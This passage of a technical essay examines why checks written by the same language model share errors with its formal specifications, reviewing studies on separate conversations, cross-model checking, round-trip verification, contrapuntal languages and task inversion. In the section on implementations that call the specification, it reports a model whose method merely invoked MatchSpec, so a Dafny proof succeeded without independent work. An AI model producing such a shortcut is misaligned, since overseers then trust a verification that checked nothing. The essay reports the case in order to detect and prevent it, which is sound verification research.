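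Samples from several models can also contain much less information than their number suggests. If n numerical estimates have the same correlation ρ between their errors, averaging them is only as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

> n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* measured a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that level, 30 estimates give about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Formulas can't be averaged like numbers, so that figure doesn't apply exactly to specifications, but shared errors also limit how much repeated checks can add.

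### Slips and misreadings

Shared errors reduce detection but don't eliminate it. Majority voting still removed about two thirds of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, and tests written after the faulty code caught some of the faults. Many mistakes in specifications are slips, where the model understands the request but writes something else. A misreading is more likely to recur in the checks, because the model will write them with the same misunderstanding.

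Knight and Leveson found both kinds of mistake in the programs they studied. One student wrote y[i] where the formula needed y[j], a slip that another programmer had no particular reason to repeat in the same place. More than one student forgot that points can also be in line at the other angle, because they didn't fully understand the geometry.

The flaw in the too-weak formula looks more like a slip. A model can write "or r = −1" without the necessary condition and still work out that the answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1. If it does, the example with −1 as a forbidden output exposes the error in the formula, even though the same model wrote both. Similarly, in *Verus-SpecGym*, gpt5.3-codex wrote correct programs for about 82% of the single-answer problems where its specification was wrong, so it could apparently understand those tasks and still get the formula wrong.

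The other 18% is a rough upper estimate of how often this model misunderstood the task, because a program can also fail for reasons unrelated to the intent. Contest problems are unusually precise, so ordinary requests probably lead to more misreadings. The assumed quarter is therefore plausible for ordinary requests, but it could be much too high or too low.

The kind of check the model writes also matters. If it writes a second complete formula for the running example, it has to avoid the same slip again. When the specification is the too-weak formula, 22 of the other 29 samples differ from it, so comparing it with one of them would usually raise an alarm. But when the specification is correct, 25 of the other 29 differ from it, so the comparison would raise an alarm even more often. Working out the answer for one short list is much easier than writing a formula, and an error in the formula's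 logic needn't affect it. Such an example can catch many of the model's own slips, but if the model has misunderstood what the user wants, the example will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

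## Making the checks more independent

Nobody can list the errors that a specification shares with its checks, because nothing flags them. But some of their causes can be removed, and the simplest precautions take almost no effort.

| Change | Cost | What becomes less likely to coincide | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the checks in a separate conversation | Almost none | Mistakes copied from the specification | The model's own habits and misreadings |
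| Use another model for the checks | Access to a second model | Habits of one particular model | Mistakes that most models make, ambiguous text |
| Use another formal language, or turn the task around | More tokens and some engineering | Slips that come from one way of writing the answer | Misreadings of the request |
| Use evidence from outside any model | People's time, or suitable records | Misreadings, in the cases that the evidence covers | All other cases, and errors in the evidence |

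### Separate conversations

Starting a new conversation for the checks stops the model from taking its expected answers from the specification. Similarly, models find more faults when they write tests before seeing the code. But mistakes can also enter both the specification and the checks through shared material, such as a list of requirements that an earlier model call extracted from the request.

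*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how much such a list can matter. It uses the numeric eligibility rules of clinical trials, such as a minimum age. One model, the Specifier, turns a trial's rules into a Dafny formula called MatchSpec. A second model, the Implementer, writes a method that decides whether a person is eligible. Dafny then tries to prove that the method answers "eligible" exactly when MatchSpec is true.

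In a first test of this set-up, both models worked from the same list of extracted facts. The proof succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but the shared list gave the models hardly any opportunity to disagree. If the list had contained "over 18" where the document had "at least 18", both models would probably have copied the mistake and the proof would still have succeeded.

Maji then had each model read the original text of 96 documents for itself. The Implementer saw the names and types of the Specifier's variables, which Dafny needs, but not the thresholds. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the proof succeeded for only 59.3% of the documents that the study could evaluate. Other pairings agreed less often:

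| Specifier | Implementer | Agreed | One side missed something | Contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |

Some contradictions were small, such as "over 18" against "at least 18", but in one document one side required an age of at least 18 and the other an age under 18. Agreement was much less common for longer specifications. GPT-4.1-mini's outputs agreed with each other on 79% of documents with one to three numeric conditions, but on only 2 of the 13 with eight or more.

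### When the implementation just calls the specification

A proof can succeed even if the second model has contributed nothing. In one case, the body of the Implementer's method consisted of a single instruction:

> eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi)

Dafny had to prove that the method's answer equals MatchSpec, which is true here by construction, however MatchSpec is defined. According to a comment in the generated code, the Implementer had found no numeric limits in its own reading.

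Maji's audit looks for this by searching the method for a call to MatchSpec. It found only this one case among 144 agreements, and removing it lowers the agreement rate of the weakest pairing from 14.3% to 13.2%. The search would miss a less direct shortcut, such as a method that reached the same formula through some other leak. A tool could prevent the direct call by waiting until each model has finished its own formula before asking Dafny to prove the two equivalent.

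### Why agreement is not accuracy

Maji had no correct answers to compare with, so none of these percentages measures accuracy. Some of the 59.3% may be shared misreadings, and when two formulas contradict each other, either or both may be wrong. The GPT-5 pairing agreed less often than GPT-4.1-mini did with itself. The data don't show whether this pairing made more mistakes or whether two different models repeated fewer of each other's mistakes.

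The two roles also had different prompts. The Specifier had to keep to the literal wording, while the Implementer had to consider the trial's intent and could infer limits that the text only implied. Some of the disagreement between two copies of the same model may therefore come from their instructions. When Maji swapped GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the prompts stayed with the roles, so the drop from 53.0% to 14.3% may be due to the models' abilities, the prompts or both.

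This design is weakest at finding requirements that the specification leaves out entirely, because the Implementer's method takes only the variables that the Specifier chose. If the Specifier overlooks a limit on body mass index, the method has no input for it, and the Implementer can't enforce the limit even if it finds one. A tool can reduce this problem by also comparing the two lists of variables, including when the proof succeeds.

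The result for a single document is not very stable either. Over three complete runs, the overall agreement rates barely changed, but only 72% of documents had the same outcome every time with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, and only 51% did with the GPT-5 pairing. It makes sense to repeat the comparison before relying on one agreement.

Despite these flaws, the study gives a good reason to separate the two readings completely. When they agree on nearly everything because they started from the same list, their agreement is very little evidence that either matches the original text.

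### A different model

Switching models should help with errors specific to one model, as it did in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues. But accurate models from different developers still share many errors. All the models in Maji's study came from OpenAI, so it can't show how much more it would help to switch developers.

The second model also needs to be good enough for the task. When GPT-4.1-nano disagreed with GPT-4.1-mini's specifications, it was usually because it had missed criteria. On average, it found only 44% of the variables that the Specifier had used. Many of these disagreements were probably false alarms, which take time to investigate and make people less likely to take later ones seriously.

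To compare checkers directly, one would take specifications already known to be right or wrong, have one model from the author's family and another from a different family check them, and count misses and false alarms for each. The closest result comes from Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, who had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 translate Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic. They used round-trip verification, which works like this:

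1. A model translates the legal rule into a formula.
2. A new call sees only the formula and describes it in English.
3. Another new call sees only this description and translates it back into a formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If the formulas differ, a model diagnoses which translation went wrong. The system repairs that step, redoes the later ones and compares the formulas again, up to three times.

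When GPT-5.2 did every step, 124 of 150 traffic rules and 60 of 76 wildlife rules ended with equivalent formulas. When Claude did only the diagnosis, 136 and 72 did. Using a model from another family therefore helped the system reach agreement, but the researchers had no correct formulas to compare against, so they couldn't tell whether it also found more errors.

A badly worded prompt may also explain part of the improvement. It told the diagnosing model to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, and GPT-5.2 blamed the first step for 84% of the traffic failures it diagnosed. When the researchers asked it to consider all the steps together, that share dropped to 9%. GPT-5.2 might have done nearly as well as Claude with the new prompt, but the researchers report no repair results with that prompt.

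The additional rules that passed with Claude's help don't seem noticeably worse than the others. Among traffic rules that passed, a rough automatic comparison of each original rule with its English description flagged 13.7% as unrelated or contradictory when GPT-5.2 did the diagnosis and 12.5% when Claude did. For wildlife rules, the figures were 20.0% and 19.4%.

### What a round trip can miss

A round trip uses the original request only in its first step. Suppose the first formula is the too-weak one from the running example. An accurate description of it would be "the result is −1 or the position of the last drop", and an accurate translation of that sentence would give the same formula. Because both translations are accurate, the formulas match and the error goes unnoticed. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of a condition that the first formula omits.

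A failed round trip can be misleading too, because the mistake may be in the description or the second formula. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formalizations without seeing the solver's verdicts:

| Round trip | Judged faithful | Minor error | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed (14 rules) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed (11 rules) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the failures in this small sample were false alarms about the original formula. Rules that passed had faithful formulas more often than rules that failed, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

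Round trips are still useful for checking whether a formula matches its English description, which matters if a person will read only the description. To catch a misreading, a person or a program also has to compare the description with the original request.

### Two languages for one specification

Changing the formal language can make a model approach the same request differently. The simplest alternative is plurality voting, in which a solver groups many sampled specifications by meaning and a tool accepts the largest group. On the running example, this method accepts the too-weak formula because the largest group contains it. Dai and colleagues therefore developed "contrapuntal languages", two small formal languages built for a single task, and a model has to formalize the request separately in each.

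The method has four steps:

1. A model writes ten valid specifications, called seeds, in ordinary logic. Some or all of them may be wrong.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments and turns each fragment into a building block, with gaps where other blocks can go. It cuts them in two different ways to make two languages.
3. The model writes ten specifications in each language from the original request.
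4. A solver expands the blocks back into ordinary logic. The tool accepts a specification only if the solver proves that it is equivalent to one from the other language.

In step 2, a solver chooses the cuts so that both languages can express every seed, but no seed has the same structure in both. The too-weak formula gives a simplified example, where □ marks a gap:

| | First language | Second language |
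|---|---|---|
| Blocks | "r = −1 or □"; "descend_at(r, a) and □"; "largest(r, a)" | "r = −1 or □"; "□ and □"; "descend_at(r, a)"; "largest(r, a)" |
| Structure of the formula | Three blocks in a chain | Four blocks, the second of which has two branches |

Renaming blocks can't turn a chain of three into a branching structure of four, so the model can't reuse its first answer with different names. It can still write the too-weak formula in either language, but the hope is that it will less often do so in both. This worked on the running example, where the accepted specifications were the correct formula, even though that formula had lost the vote in ordinary logic.

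### How reliable the accepted specifications were

Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini and with Qwen3.6-Flash in thinking and non-thinking modes. Each method could use 30 model responses per task. A specification counted as correct if it accepted all the tested right outputs and rejected a wrong output from every mutant. These are averages over the three model settings:

| Method | HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | HumanEval+: accepted specifications that were correct | LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that were correct |
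|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 73.3% | 33% | 48.8% | 20% |
| Round-trip verification | 64.6% | 37% | 52.0% | 18% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 29.8% | 51% | 8.8% | 47% |

The correctness figures give each task equal weight, so tasks with many accepted specifications don't dominate.

Multiplying the averages gives rough figures for 100 HumanEval+ tasks. Voting would accept specifications for 73 tasks, of which about 24 would be right and 49 wrong. The contrapuntal-language method would accept about 30, of which about half would be wrong. It gives up some correct specifications but avoids many more wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a person can handle the remaining 70 tasks. Even in its best setting, Qwen3.6-Flash with thinking on HumanEval+, 65% of the specifications it accepted were correct.

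Coverage could not have been much higher without adding wrong answers, because only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct specification among the initial samples. Dai and colleagues treat these figures as the upper limit for correct acceptance.

An important weakness of the comparison is that the methods accept specifications for different sets of tasks. A method that accepts fewer specifications may look more accurate simply because it skips the difficult tasks. A vote that accepted a group only if it contained at least half the samples would also skip more tasks and probably be right more often. Without a comparison in which the methods accept specifications for the same share of tasks, it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from using two languages.

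The direct measurement of shared errors shows a smaller effect. The researchers took pairs of wrong specifications and counted how often both were wrong in exactly the same way:

| | Both in ordinary logic | One in each new language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.1% | 5.7% |

The second language removed only about an eighth of the coincidences on HumanEval+ but over 40% on LiveCodeBench. Using different languages therefore reduces shared errors, though many remain. The improvement in correctness on HumanEval+ probably also depends on rejecting uncertain cases.

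Another experiment made two languages from separate halves of the seeds. It dropped the requirements that every seed fit both languages and have a different structure in each. Average correctness per task fell by about a third. The requirements clearly help, but the experiment removed them together, so it doesn't show which matters more.

In most of the remaining wrong acceptances, none of the seeds was correct. Both languages come from the same ten seeds, so if the model misinterpreted the request in all of them, the building blocks may do little to correct the error. The method also sometimes accepts nothing, because the model writes invalid formulas in the unfamiliar languages or the solver runs out of time.

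Dai and colleagues report that their method used about 40% more tokens than voting on average, and two and a half times as many as a round trip. For GPT-5.4 mini on HumanEval+, it used about 50,000 tokens per task, compared with 39,000 for voting. This is a modest expense, and building and checking the languages may be the greater obstacle.

### Turning the task around

A tool can also give the model a different task whose answer has a known relationship to the original answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to select correct programs. For example, if the original program squares a number, the model also writes a program that lists every number with a given square. Given 4, it should return −2 and 2. The tool then runs both programs to check whether their results are consistent with each other.

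Writing the inverse program usually requires a different algorithm, so the model is less likely to make a matching mistake. Checking that the two programs fit is also a strict test, because each possible behaviour of the first, right or wrong, matches only one behaviour of the second, but a weak postcondition can accept many wrong programs.

A postcondition can also repeat a program's error. In one of the study's examples, a valid selection had to contain at least as many black balls as white ones. GPT-4o wrote a program that always selected equal numbers of each. It then independently wrote a postcondition with the same flawed calculation, so the postcondition accepted the program's wrong answers.

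Turning the task around can help even if the model becomes no more accurate, because two samples for the same task can agree on a wrong answer more often than on the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and three different wrong answers 50%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two samples for the same task agree on the right answer with probability 0.2² = 0.04, and on a wrong one with probability 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Only 0.04/0.34, or 12%, of the agreements are on the right answer.

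Now suppose the right answer to the inverse task is just as likely, but the matching wrong answers have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 20%. A wrong match then has probability:

> 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.17

The share of agreements that are right rises to 0.04/0.21, or 19%. The model makes as many mistakes as before, but its most common mistakes no longer match each other. In the 2025 paper, Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified model of this kind, there is always some change of task that improves the result on average. The proof assumes that the new task doesn't make the right answer much harder to find. It doesn't establish that inverting a task is such a change, so experiments would have to test that.

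They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 LiveCodeBench problems. A program that was consistent with an inverse or similar transformed program was 14 to 17 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that satisfied a generated postcondition. They also compared the complete tool with a strict vote that selects an answer only if at least half the samples agree. The tool's selections were correct about 7 percentage points more often than the vote's. This smaller gain is probably a better estimate of the benefit of the extra work, since both methods could decline to answer.

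Superficial changes to the task, such as translating it from English into Chinese or shifting a value by one, made an agreement only slightly more informative. Asking a model the same question in different words is therefore unlikely to make the checks much more independent.

The study uses the idea to select programs, not to test specifications, but it could be applied most easily to examples. This would mean choosing an output first and asking the model for an input that produces it. Doing so may avoid a calculation error, but a model that misinterprets "drop" will probably do so whether it starts from the input or the output.

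### A formal step that exposed a bug

Formalizing a request can also improve checks by making each requirement explicit. In *LLM2Alloy*, Rashid and Malik (2026) tried this on Flipper, a Python library for switching software features on and off. Its documentation states that every feature flag has a unique name, but the library accepts a second flag with the same name.

GPT-4o translated the documentation into an Alloy specification, then wrote tests from that specification in a separate step. The specification included unique names as a condition to check. In all three runs, this led to a test that created the same flag twice and expected an error. The library raised none, so the test failed and revealed the bug.

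GPT-4o wrote 37 tests per run directly from the documentation. They covered 68% of the code's branches and all passed, but none used a duplicate name. Coverage couldn't have revealed this omission, because the library had no code for rejecting duplicates.

GPT-4o also wrote an Alloy specification from the library's source code. Both specifications required names to be unique, but the one based on the code stated this as a fact, which Alloy assumes rather than checks. All the tests based on this specification also passed.

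This is a single bug in one of two libraries, and Rashid and Malik had not yet reported it to the maintainers. They also didn't try a simpler alternative, such as having GPT-4o list every requirement in English and write a test for each, which might have found the bug without Alloy. Either extra step makes it harder to skip a requirement, but it can't correct a requirement that the model gets wrong.

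### Evidence from outside any model

An example from the user can expose a misreading that every model shares. If she wants every copy of a repeated number removed, her example [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] → [1, 3, 4] contradicts a specification that keeps one copy, even if all the model-written checks agree with that specification. Ideally, she supplies the output before she sees a model's answer.

In the earlier illustration of Bayes' rule, when a quarter of the wrong specifications shared an error with the checks, a specification that passed had a 14% chance of being wrong. More model-written examples could lower that chance to 11% at best, but one example from the user would lower it to about 9% if it exposed half of the shared errors. That proportion is an assumption, but it is plausible if the user chooses an example that tests the part of her request most open to misunderstanding.

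Even a few trustworthy examples can make a large difference, as Lee and Heo found with three per problem. Their examples were all positive and helped little with specifications that were too weak, so a user should also give at least one output she would reject.

One or two of the user's examples are worth keeping out of the original prompt, because an example is a better test if the model hasn't seen it. A model that sees an example while writing the specification can fit the formula to that case and still get similar ones wrong. But an example left out of the prompt might have prevented a misreading, so the one that best explains the request should go in the prompt and a different one should stay out.

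When a system already exists, records of its behaviour are another source of examples. Logs can supply thousands of inputs and their outputs, none of which depend on how a model reads the request. They also include combinations of inputs that neither the user nor a model would have thought of. But they cover few rare situations, and they can contain the old system's bugs. For example, a log from Flipper would show it accepting duplicate names. If that entry were used as a positive example, it would count against a correct specification.

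An output logged from the old system may be wrong, so when the specification rejects one, a person can decide whether the old system or the specification is at fault. Bug reports can help, because they describe outputs that somebody has already said were not what they wanted. These outputs make good negative examples, and unlike most examples written by a model, they come from mistakes that have caused trouble in practice.
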